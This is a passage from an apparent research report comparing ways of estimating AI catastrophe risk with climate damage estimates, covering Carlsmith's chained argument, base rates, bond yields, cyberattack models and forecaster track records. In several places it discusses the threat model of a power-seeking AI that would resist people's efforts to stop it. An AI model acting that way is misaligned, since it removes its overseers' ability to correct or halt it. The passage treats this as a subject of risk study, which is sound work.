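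Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave overall estimates from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, with a median of about 3 percent. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the third step a probability of 0.1 percent and the fifth 0.5 percent. Splitting the argument into steps makes it easy to see where he and Carlsmith disagree, but it provides no data for deciding who is right.

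### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or 1.6 percent overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method put his chance at 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of passing the fifth should be higher than 50 percent.

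The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016) quotes him in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* as saying that forecasters have to assume at each stage that every earlier one happened. In Carlsmith's chain, an AI that has already done a trillion dollars of damage has got past testing, regulation and commercial caution, so forecasters estimating the next step should trust such defences less than they do today.

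People may also hesitate to write probabilities near 100 percent. If six steps each have a 95 percent chance, the chance of all six is 74 percent, but a cautious forecaster who writes 80 percent for each gets 26 percent. A catastrophe also may not need every step. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimate a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for routes that the six steps leave out.

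Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Some disasters require many things to go wrong, and a forecaster who gives a single overall number can easily forget that. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He concedes that this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

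The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to assess the same argument, and their answers are better evidence. By May 2023 their median probabilities for the six steps were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent, which multiply to 0.2 percent. Their median for the whole argument was 1 percent, five times as high. Multiplying medians can distort a result, so the gap for a typical forecaster may be smaller. But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, also gave an overall estimate higher than the product of his steps, 65 percent compared with 44 percent. Most of the other reviewers' overall figures match the products of their steps, so they don't show what those reviewers would have said if asked for an overall estimate directly.

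Part of the disagreement is moral, and no measurement of AI systems could settle that part. Carlsmith was 95 percent sure that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' median estimate was 40 percent.

A chain of this kind is more like enumeration in climate economics than regression. Adding up climate harms by sector leaves out the sectors nobody has studied, just as multiplying the steps of a single route leaves out the other routes. Both omissions make the estimate too low. Unlike AI risk researchers, climate researchers can measure at least some of their components, such as the land lost to a given rise in sea level.

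### Choosing a base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an event in similar past cases. No technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity, but a record without any cases doesn't imply a probability of zero. A simple correction, Laplace's rule, estimates the probability as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of past cases and s is the number in which the event happened. Suppose we compare AI with 1,000 important inventions, none of which caused such a catastrophe. The rule gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. If we compare it only with ten technologies that transformed the whole economy, such as farming and electricity, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8 percent. The historical facts are the same in both calculations, and the eighty-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of comparison.

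Some people compare AI to a new species rather than a new technology. They note that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, apparently because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but sees two weaknesses. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in human evolution.

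Fodor prefers to compare warnings about AI with earlier predictions of the end of the world, which have a very poor record. Predictions of extinction could hardly have a better record, since nobody would be left to record one that came true. This reasoning doesn't apply to disasters with many survivors. The Black Death killed up to half the population in parts of Europe, so losses on that scale are possible, but it was caused by a disease rather than a technology.

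*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls such estimates "pseudo-quantification" in its subtitle. The term fits Laplace's rule here, because the formula makes a debatable choice of comparison look like a calculation.

### What interest rates might reveal

Prices in financial markets are observed every day, and investors lose money if they get them wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a blog post, and later in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that expectations about AI should affect long-term interest rates. Their starting point is a standard formula:

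r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the expected growth of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, including because they might not be alive to enjoy it. The term σ measures how much they want to keep consumption steady over time.

Suppose ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1. If people expect growth of 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If they expect AI to raise growth to 30 percent, the rate is 31 percent. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Expecting extinction also raises the rate, by raising ρ, because there is no point in saving for a future without people.

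The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues' model gave a rate of 2.8 percent with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9 percent under a well-known forecast of its arrival. They concluded that either investors did not expect such AI within the next few decades or the market was badly wrong.

This is evidence about when investors expect powerful AI, but very weak evidence about whether they expect it to be dangerous. The 5.9 percent figure is based on a 15 percent chance that the AI, once built, wipes out humanity. When Chow and colleagues changed that chance from zero to 100 percent, the interest rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, so investors would want nearly the same rate whether they expected AI to make life much better or to wipe out humanity.

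Chow and colleagues also found almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more where a new AIDS treatment had raised life expectancy, and in a few studies, people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. Those studies support the reasoning but can't show how large the effect would be across a whole bond market.

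Uncertainty about economic growth leads people to save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate in the formula by ½σ² times the variance of growth. With σ at 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reduction is 2 points. News that made both great wealth and severe hardship more likely could therefore leave the interest rate unchanged.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss a related exception, in which AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want. Money would then still be valuable in a rich future, so the prospect of growth wouldn't discourage saving, though the prospect of extinction still would. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households will control AI labour in proportion to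 their wealth, so the interest rate also depends on how hard people compete to build up wealth before the AI arrives.

Investors may also be unable to profit from expecting a catastrophe, because a bet on rising rates pays nothing if humanity dies before the market reacts. Chow and colleagues answer that an investor could borrow cheaply and spend the money now. But she would still owe the debt if she was wrong, and few people are likely to plan their finances around human extinction.

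### How bonds react to new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at changes in interest rates instead of their level. They studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

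If extinction risk raises interest rates, a fall in rates could mean that investors had become less worried about extinction. Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points or expected consumption growth by 0.049 points. The extreme outcome could be extinction or a world of such plenty that money no longer matters.

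On the first reading, the yearly probability would have fallen by about 2.9 points if the effects of all 30 releases added up, so it must have been at least 2.9 percent in late 2022. That comes to nearly 60 percent over thirty years. It would also have added almost 3 points to the real interest rate, which was then only 1.6 percent in total. Some other explanation for most of the fall seems more likely.

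Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations. Good news about AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving the buyers of safe bonds to expect less. It may enrich households that save a lot, or improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds safer. They say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

The result also depends on which releases count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, and finds that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around a typical open-weight release. When open and closed models are both included, the cumulative effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

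Bond prices reflect what investors expect, so economists who use them to estimate AI risk are collecting opinions, though without a survey. Even a reliable estimate from the bond market would therefore not measure AI risk the way a regression measures the effect of past heat. Investors have more reason than survey respondents to be careful, but they read the same news and may share the same mistakes.

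### Models of AI-assisted attacks

Quantitative risk models start from measured abilities of AI systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine such models, each for a different kind of cyberattack. The researchers divide an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. They estimate how AI with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the success rate and the amount of harm.

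Suppose 1,000 criminals each attack twice a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and cause $100,000 of damage with each success. The yearly loss is 1,000 × 2 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $10 million. If AI brings in 200 more criminals and raises the success rate to 7 percent, the loss rises to $16.8 million. Since nobody knows these inputs exactly, the researchers give each a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws values from the ranges many times and records the spread of results.

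The benchmark scores are measured, but risk modellers use judgement to convert a score into a success rate. A model that solves 80 percent of the problems in a test may help a real criminal a great deal or hardly at all, because real targets have defenders who notice intrusions. Climate economists estimate the equivalent relationship with a regression. Risk modellers could do the same if they had records of many attacks, with and without AI, by criminals of similar skill.

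Breaking the estimate into parts still makes it easier to correct. If losses turn out higher than the model predicted, researchers can check whether the error was in the number of attackers or in their success rate and fix that part, which they can't do with a single probability of doom. But the nine models cover only cyberattacks, and a good estimate of losses from data theft would barely help researchers estimate the risk of extinction.

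### Extrapolating from incidents

Records of accidents, crimes and financial losses are the closest equivalent to the data used in climate regressions. But they cover only small harms, and they often don't separate harms caused by AI from those with other causes, as in the FBI's figures for cyber-enabled crime.

Extrapolating from small disasters to huge ones requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose AI incidents that kill at least ten people happen once a year. If incidents ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, one that killed at least 800 million people would happen about once in 80 million years, and the chance of one by 2100 would be about 0.0001 percent. If frequency falls only with the square root of the death toll, one would happen about once in 9,000 years, and the chance by 2100 would be about 0.8 percent.

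We could hardly distinguish between these cases with ten years of data. We would expect one incident with at least 100 deaths in the first case and about three in the second, and either number could easily occur by chance in either case. Yet the two cases give estimates of catastrophe that differ by a factor of about 9,000.

The worst disasters may also have different causes from the small ones. Carlsmith points out that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread, whereas an AI seeking power would resist people's efforts to stop it. Records of software errors and fraud are little help in estimating how often an AI will do that. Incident data could, however, test the middle of his argument. His first four steps imply a 14 percent chance by 2070 of more than $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people would notice such damage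 long before they could tell whether the last two steps hold.

### Whether these estimates are lower than surveys

None of these methods estimates the risk of AI catastrophe as directly from data as regression estimates climate damage. Bond yields, benchmark scores and incident counts are real data, but only judgement or a disputed model links them to a catastrophe. Economists also disagree about their equations, as the huge range of climate regression results shows, but they can at least observe both warming and income.

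The estimates made without a survey aren't consistently lower either. Carlsmith's first figure, 5 percent, matches AI researchers' median answer to AI Impacts' general question, and his revised figure is more than double that. Fodor's 0.05 percent is about an eighth of the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, although he counted outcomes other than extinction and looked twenty years further ahead. Market prices and cyberattack models have not produced a usable figure for catastrophe.

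The best evidence that different methods give different estimates comes from the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument. They gave a lower figure when they estimated the risk step by step than when they estimated it directly. But both figures came from their own judgement, so comparing them can't show which was closer to the truth.

Surveys and chained probability estimates also influence each other. Carlsmith's estimate was in the background material for the 2022 tournament, and one participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into his breakdown. Some of the tournament's answers were therefore chained estimates themselves, so agreement between the tournament's answers and Carlsmith's estimate is weak evidence that either is right.

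## How a probability of catastrophe differs from a damage function

Climate economists and AI forecasters report different kinds of number, so a reader couldn't compare them directly even if both were perfectly accurate. A damage function gives the average loss at a stated level of warming:

D(T) = E[L | T]

L is the loss, T is the warming, and the vertical bar means "given". E is the expected value, the average of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities. An AI forecast usually has another form:

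P(L ≥ ℓ by year t)

This is the probability that the loss will reach a threshold ℓ, such as the deaths of a tenth of humanity, by year t.

Insurers use both kinds of number. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, uses "conditional" loss for the loss in a disaster scenario, assuming the disaster has happened. It distinguishes this from the expected loss, which also takes account of the disaster's probability. Surveys of AI catastrophe give the probability, but only a minimum for the loss.

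### From a probability to an expected loss

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that AI will kill at least 10 percent of people. Her expected death toll is lowest if AI kills exactly 10 percent in the bad case and nobody otherwise. The average is then 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent of humanity, which is about 80 million people. In general,

E[L] ≥ ℓ × P(L ≥ ℓ)

Expected deaths could be far higher. They would be 10 percent of humanity if every catastrophe killed everyone, and about 19 percent if AI also killed almost a tenth of humanity whenever deaths stayed below the threshold. The same forecast is consistent with expected deaths from 1 to 19 percent.

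Adding a forecast of extinction raises the minimum number of expected deaths. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave 12 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3 percent for extinction. Someone who held both views would give a 3 percent chance that everyone dies and a further 9 percent chance that at least a tenth do. Their expected deaths would be at least 3.9 percent of humanity, compared with 1.2 percent from the catastrophe forecast alone. For the median superforecaster, the minimum rises from 0.21 to 0.55 percent.

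More thresholds would help further. Pindyck, who asked climate experts about several sizes of loss, illustrates his method with a hypothetical expert who gives a 75 percent chance of losing at least 2 percent of GDP, 25 percent for at least 5, 15 percent for at least 10, 9 percent for at least 20 and 4 percent for at least 50. Treating each loss as equal to the highest threshold it reaches gives a minimum expected loss of 5.1 percent of GDP. Any one of her answers alone would have given a minimum of 2 percent or less. Her 4 percent chance of losing at least half of GDP contributes 2 percentage points to the total, more than any other outcome.

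Climate damage is measured in lost income and an AI catastrophe in deaths, so comparing them also requires a price for a life. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, values a life at roughly a hundred times a person's consumption. If that means yearly consumption, an expected loss of 1 percent of the population is equivalent to losing one year of the world's consumption. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that is about 1.4 percent a year, close to the 1.5 percent loss that Tol's quadratic curve gives for 3°C of warming. But the 1 percent was a minimum, and Weitzman suspects that a value based on individual deaths is much too low for the end of civilisation.

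### What each answer averages over

The world has already warmed by more than 1°C, so economists can look for damage at the lower end of their curve, but this helps much less at the upper end. Suppose two curves give a loss of 2 percent of income at 3°C, one rising with the square of warming and the other with its fourth power. At 1.2°C they differ by less than 0.3 percent of income, which would be very hard to detect, but at 6°C the losses are 8 and 32 percent.

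Forecasters of AI catastrophe don't have even a lower end to observe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1 percent a year, there would be a 99.6 percent chance of seeing none in the four years since the release of ChatGPT. At 2 percent a year, that chance would still be 92 percent. Older disasters help little, because they had other causes. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* compares the largest losses of human life in history, from wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and notes that technological disasters killed far fewer people.

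A median also means something different in each field. Howard and Sylvan asked each economist for a median loss, and the middle answer at 3°C was 5 percent, which is a typical economist's central forecast. When the median AI expert gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, her central forecast is no catastrophe, as it is for anyone who puts the risk below 50 percent.

The same beliefs can therefore look mild in a climate survey and alarming in an AI survey. An economist might see a 96 percent chance that 3°C of warming will cost 4 percent of income and a 4 percent chance that it will destroy the whole economy. Her median and 95th percentile losses are both 4 percent, so her answers to Howard and Sylvan's questions would not reflect the possibility of disaster. Her expected loss is 7.8 percent. If a researcher asked her for the probability of losing at least half of world income, she would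 say 4 percent, which would leave out the smaller loss she considers most likely.

Reporting only the median respondent also hides how far experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

Howard and Sylvan also told respondents how much the world would warm, so they didn't have to predict emissions. An overall forecast of climate damage would have to average over possible temperatures. Tol's quadratic curve gives losses of 0.7 percent at 2°C and 2.7 percent at 4°C. If those temperatures were equally likely, the average loss would be 1.7 percent, slightly more than the loss at 3°C, because damage rises faster than warming.

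AI forecasters usually do this averaging in their heads, over a much wider range of futures. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 50 percent chance that, if they did, they would agree by 2050. This implies about a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 4 percent might think it is 10 percent with AGI and zero without it. Another might give the same estimate because she is certain that AGI will arrive and thinks it will be fairly safe.

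Expected laws complicate AI forecasts in the same way. When a question fixes the amount of warming, new limits on emissions can't change an economist's answer, and Pindyck told his respondents to assume no further limits. Most AI questions leave policy open, so respondents allow for whatever they expect governments to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75 percent chance by 2034.

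Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent without such restrictions and 4 percent with them, and thinks the restrictions are 75 percent likely to be adopted. Her overall forecast is 8 percent. It is that low only because she expects legislators to act, so a legislator would be wrong to take it as a sign that restrictions are not urgent. The legislator needs to know how much the restrictions would reduce the risk, which in this forecast is 16 percentage points.

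### Catastrophe risk by speed of AI progress

The same 2026 survey contains the closest AI counterpart to a damage function. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI catastrophe would be if AI progress by 2030 were slow, and how likely if it were rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

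| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

By 2100, rapid progress raises the minimum expected deaths from 0.2 to 1 percent of humanity. The 2030 ratio of 12.5 is fragile, because it would be 5 if the median expert had answered 0.2 percent instead of 0.08 percent under slow progress.

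The ratio may also fall because the scenarios specify progress only up to 2030. AI that improves slowly until 2030 could improve very quickly after 2035, and forecasters have to allow for that in their later forecasts under slow progress. Estimating climate damage in 2100 from only the temperature in 2030 would be a similar task.

Under rapid progress, the forecasts imply a risk of roughly 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent a year afterwards. The lower risk after 2050 fits the experts' written reasons. Both optimists and pessimists thought rapid progress was dangerous because it left society and governments less time to adapt. That problem should ease as the decades pass.

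The gap between the two AI scenarios is much harder to measure than a difference in warming, which anyone can measure in degrees, because "rapid progress" bundles together many abilities that may not advance together. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used very similar scenarios in a survey about the US economy. In its slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, which is far from a world without AI. Its rapid scenario includes AI that writes prize-worthy books and robots that can help in any home or factory. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the institute for making respondents choose between only three scenarios.

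The published catastrophe forecasts omit the third scenario, moderate progress, which economists consider the most likely. On average, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2 and 10 percent, these weights give an overall risk of 3 to 7 percent by 2100. This estimate is rough because it combines one group's view of progress with another group's view of the danger.

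The fivefold ratio is not a measured effect of AI progress either, because, as Karger and colleagues warn, a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too. A race between governments, for example, might both speed up AI and make war more likely. Differences in the pace of AI progress therefore don't approximate a random experiment the way hot years do.

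Respondents also have to decide which disasters to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent and attributed about two-thirds of total risk to AI. Some forecasters argued that AI would become so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI would remain substantial. Two experts could agree on the probability of an engineered plague, yet one might classify it as an AI catastrophe and the other as a biological one.

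When Karger and colleagues asked economists about AI in much the same form as a climate damage survey, the economists expected rapid progress to be a benefit. The median economist expected US output to grow by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s with rapid progress, compared with 2.5 percent overall. This would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050. The survey asked only for the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 would fall below the lowest percentile it recorded. An economist could therefore expect AI to make the country much richer and still see a 5 percent chance that it will kill a tenth of humanity.

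The institute's 2026 survey contains one forecast that readers can compare with past losses. Americans reported $10.3 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses in 2031 to be $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion, or 52 percent more, with rapid progress. This forecast is much closer to a damage function because it gives a dollar amount for each scenario and the early part of the curve consists of losses already reported.

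The same experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely. These views can be consistent, because a modest change in ordinary losses can accompany a large change in the risk of extreme ones. For example, if losses follow an exponential distribution, in which larger losses are steadily rarer, raising the average by half increases the probability of a loss above roughly five times the original average fivefold, from 0.8 to 4 percent.

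### When extreme losses dominate the average

Weitzman argued that extreme losses could matter more than everything else in a climate damage estimate. He started from the fact that a limited record contains little information about rare events. Suppose economists know that outcomes follow a bell curve but have to estimate its width from the data. The true curve may be wider than it looks, so they have to average over the possible widths. The resulting distribution closely resembles a bell curve near the middle but has a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

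People also suffer more from losing a dollar when they are poor. Economists often represent this with a formula that *Quantitative Methods in Finance (2026)* restates in its account of Weitzman's argument:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

U is well-being, C is consumption, and η measures aversion to risk. As consumption approaches zero, the value of one more unit of it rises without limit. Weitzman proved that, under his assumptions, this value rises faster than the probability of consumption that low falls. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is then infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

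To argue that climate change might have such a tail, he combined 22 studies of how much the world warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and added an allowance for greenhouse gases released from thawing soils. He estimated a 5 percent chance of warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance of warming above 20°C over roughly two centuries. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

The example in the table shows why a 1 percent chance could matter so much. It uses Weitzman's probabilities, with the two extreme cases treated as separate. The losses are invented, and η is set to 2.

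| Warming | Probability | Loss of consumption | Share of expected loss in money | Share of expected loss in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10°C | 94% | 2% | 35% | 2% |
| 10–20°C | 5% | 50% | 47% | 5% |
| Above 20°C | 1% | 99% | 18% | 93% |

If the worst case left people with 0.1 percent of their consumption instead of 1 percent, the expected loss in money would hardly change, but the expected loss in well-being would be about ten times as large. Nobody can estimate that difference from past temperatures and incomes.

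Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to the value of a life. Under his formula, if avoiding the end of civilisation is worth a thousand times a person's consumption, people should give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent risk of civilisation ending. If it is worth a hundred times their consumption, they should give up 33 percent. The result depends heavily on this multiple, which Weitzman admitted nobody knows.

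An economist who accepts this argument needs the probability of an unprecedented disaster, as an AI forecaster does. A regression on ordinary hot years can't provide that probability. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about these basic ideas than about the theorem's mathematics.

Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only under strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that under the usual formula for well-being, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of a collision. He also criticises Weitzman for averaging the upper limits of separate studies, which exaggerates the uncertainty unless all the studies use the same data. He concludes from 400,000 years of ice-core records that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by no more than about 12°C.

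Nordhaus then used falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to examine how quickly economic disasters become rarer as they get larger. He concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply. With a typical estimate of the tail's thickness, the expected value of extra consumption would be infinite only if η were at least 4, but Weitzman considered 2 plausible.

This is a strong objection to an infinite loss but a weaker one to a very large loss. The countries in Nordhaus's data collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid. The observations at the far end of his tail all come from Liberia. Extending this data to a collapse of the whole world economy takes as much judgement as extending a list of AI accidents to human extinction. A limit on warming doesn't limit the damage either, since nobody has observed an economy in a world 12°C warmer.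 Nordhaus accepts that extreme events can greatly affect the best policy even when the expected loss is finite.

Economists can include such an event in a climate model by giving it a yearly probability and a finite cost. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks (2015)* does this for a climate tipping point. Its most pessimistic settings gave a social cost of $568 per tonne of carbon, and assuming stronger risk aversion raised this to $817. The settings reflect a range of scientific opinion, so the model's estimate of extreme damage still relies on expert judgement.

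Both economists listed AI among possible catastrophes, Weitzman as "runaway computer systems" and Nordhaus as "robotic enslavement". Weitzman considered climate change the most critical of the dangers he listed, but conceded that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He thought his argument applied most strongly where people have little data or prior knowledge to limit the worst case, and AI forecasters have less of both than climate scientists do.

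## Whether the estimates have been checked against events

Most of the harm that economists and AI forecasters predict is decades away, but researchers can already check some of their shorter-term estimates against events.

### Adding climate losses to growth forecasts

Damage functions are hard to check because nobody can observe what a country would have earned without warming. In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) used International Monetary Fund (IMF) growth forecasts as a substitute for that missing observation. IMF economists forecast growth in more than 180 countries up to five years ahead, drawing on detailed knowledge of each economy. Emmerling and colleagues found no sign that the forecasters systematically used climate projections in the period studied. If warming lowers growth, these forecasts should therefore be too high by roughly the amount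 of the damage.

Suppose the IMF predicts that a country will grow by 10 percent over five years, and it grows by 7 percent. A damage function that implies a 1 percent loss lowers the forecast to about 9 percent and cuts the error from 3 percentage points to about 2. One that implies an 8 percent loss lowers the forecast to about 1 percent and raises the error to almost 6 points.

To check that the forecasts ignored climate, the researchers ran Burke's regression on both actual and forecast growth. Actual growth followed his curve, but forecasts made a year or more ahead mostly did not. This also counts against the criticism that temperature in such regressions merely stands in for slow changes in a country's institutions. IMF economists know about those changes, so if the criticism were right, the curve should have appeared in their forecasts too. The check does less to answer Curtin and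 Burgess, who worry about disasters that happened to fall in hot or cold years, because IMF economists can't foresee disasters such as genocides.

Emmerling and colleagues then tested nine damage functions on five overlapping periods, from 2011–2015 to 2015–2019, leaving out the financial crisis and the pandemic. Without correction, the forecasts missed by an average of 6.25 percent of a country's starting income per person. The table gives the results for six of the functions, including COACCH, which builds up losses sector by sector in an equilibrium model.

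| Correction to the IMF forecasts | Reduction in average error (percentage points) | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Howard and Sterner's synthesis | 0.36 | 5.8% |
| COACCH | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| Kalkuhl and Wenz | 0.10 | 1.6% |
| DICE (2023) | 0.06 | 1.0% |
| Burke and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| Bilal and Känzig | −0.25 | −4.0% |
| Subtracting the IMF's average over-optimism | 0.56 | 9.0% |

The last row subtracts the average error from the IMF forecasts without using climate, and this works better than any of the damage functions. IMF forecasts have tended to be too optimistic since the 1970s, before the world had warmed much, so a function that predicts losses everywhere will improve them even if warming did no harm. Most of the improvement came from correcting the average across countries, and several functions made it harder to predict which countries would do better than others. Howard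 and Sterner's first place among the damage functions is therefore weak evidence that their fairly large losses are right.

The test is more informative about very large losses. Bilal and Känzig's function implied that income per person would shrink or stagnate between 2014 and 2019 in several countries where it actually grew, in some cases faster than the IMF had forecast. The implied losses were hardest to reconcile with actual growth in countries such as Canada, Japan, Egypt and Madagascar. The function could be right only if these economies would have grown much faster without warming than the IMF expected, and IMF forecasts are usually too high already. Still, the result depends partly on how one measures the error. When Emmerling and colleagues looked only at the total error at the end of five years, Bilal and Känzig's function improved the forecasts.

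Smaller losses are almost impossible to test over such a short period. Global warming rose from about 0.9°C to 1.1°C between 2014 and 2019. A quadratic curve through DICE's basic loss of 1.6 percent at 3°C implies that this extra warming cost 0.07 percent of income. A quadratic curve through the median of Howard and Sylvan's survey, 5 percent at 3°C, implies 0.22 percent. Neither loss would stand out against an average forecast error of 6.25 percent. None of the nine functions came directly from an expert survey, and the test could hardly have shown whether the surveyed economists were too pessimistic.

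Emmerling and colleagues warn against using their results to reject long-run projections. A small yearly effect can build up over decades, and their data can't show whether it does. They also measured only GDP, which leaves out harm to health and ecosystems. Using a weighted average of five functions that did well, they estimate that warming since 2010 had lowered European GDP by about 1 percent by 2023. More than half of the weight went to Howard and Sterner's function, and the IMF's optimism had improved that function's score.

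### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Researchers can also check the experts themselves using Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke. They add "seed" questions to a survey, choosing ones whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. Experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. Over twenty seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's 5th to 95th percentile ranges should contain the true value about eighteen times. The ranges also have to be reasonably narrow, because an answer of "between 0 and 100 percent" is always correct but uninformative.

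The researchers then give more weight to experts who do well on both counts. If one economist expects a climate loss of 2 percent and another expects 10 percent, a simple average gives 6 percent. If the first economist gets a weight of 0.8 based on the seed questions and the second gets 0.2, the weighted average is 3.6 percent. If the second economist had done better and the weights were reversed, the average would be 8.4 percent, so the method is not inherently biased toward low estimates.

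Howard and Sylvan's 2021 survey contained one question that could serve as a seed question. In early February 2021, before the official figure was available, they asked economists how much world GDP had changed in 2020. The typical answer was a fall of 3 percent, which was about right. But a single question is a weak test, because an economist who gets such questions right only half the time still has an even chance of passing it. Estimates of the pandemic's effect on GDP were also in the news by then, so a good answer may show only that the economist had read them.

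Howard and Sylvan also pointed out that economists expected a larger loss from 3°C of warming than from the pandemic. This comparison makes the climate loss look relatively worse than it is, because the 3 percent pandemic loss is a fall from the previous year's output, whereas the 5 percent climate loss is relative to a world without warming. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 3 percent in 2020, the pandemic loss was nearly 6 percent when measured the same way as the climate loss.

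### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 resolved questions out of the tournament's 172. Four were about AI performance, three on benchmarks and one at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

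| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

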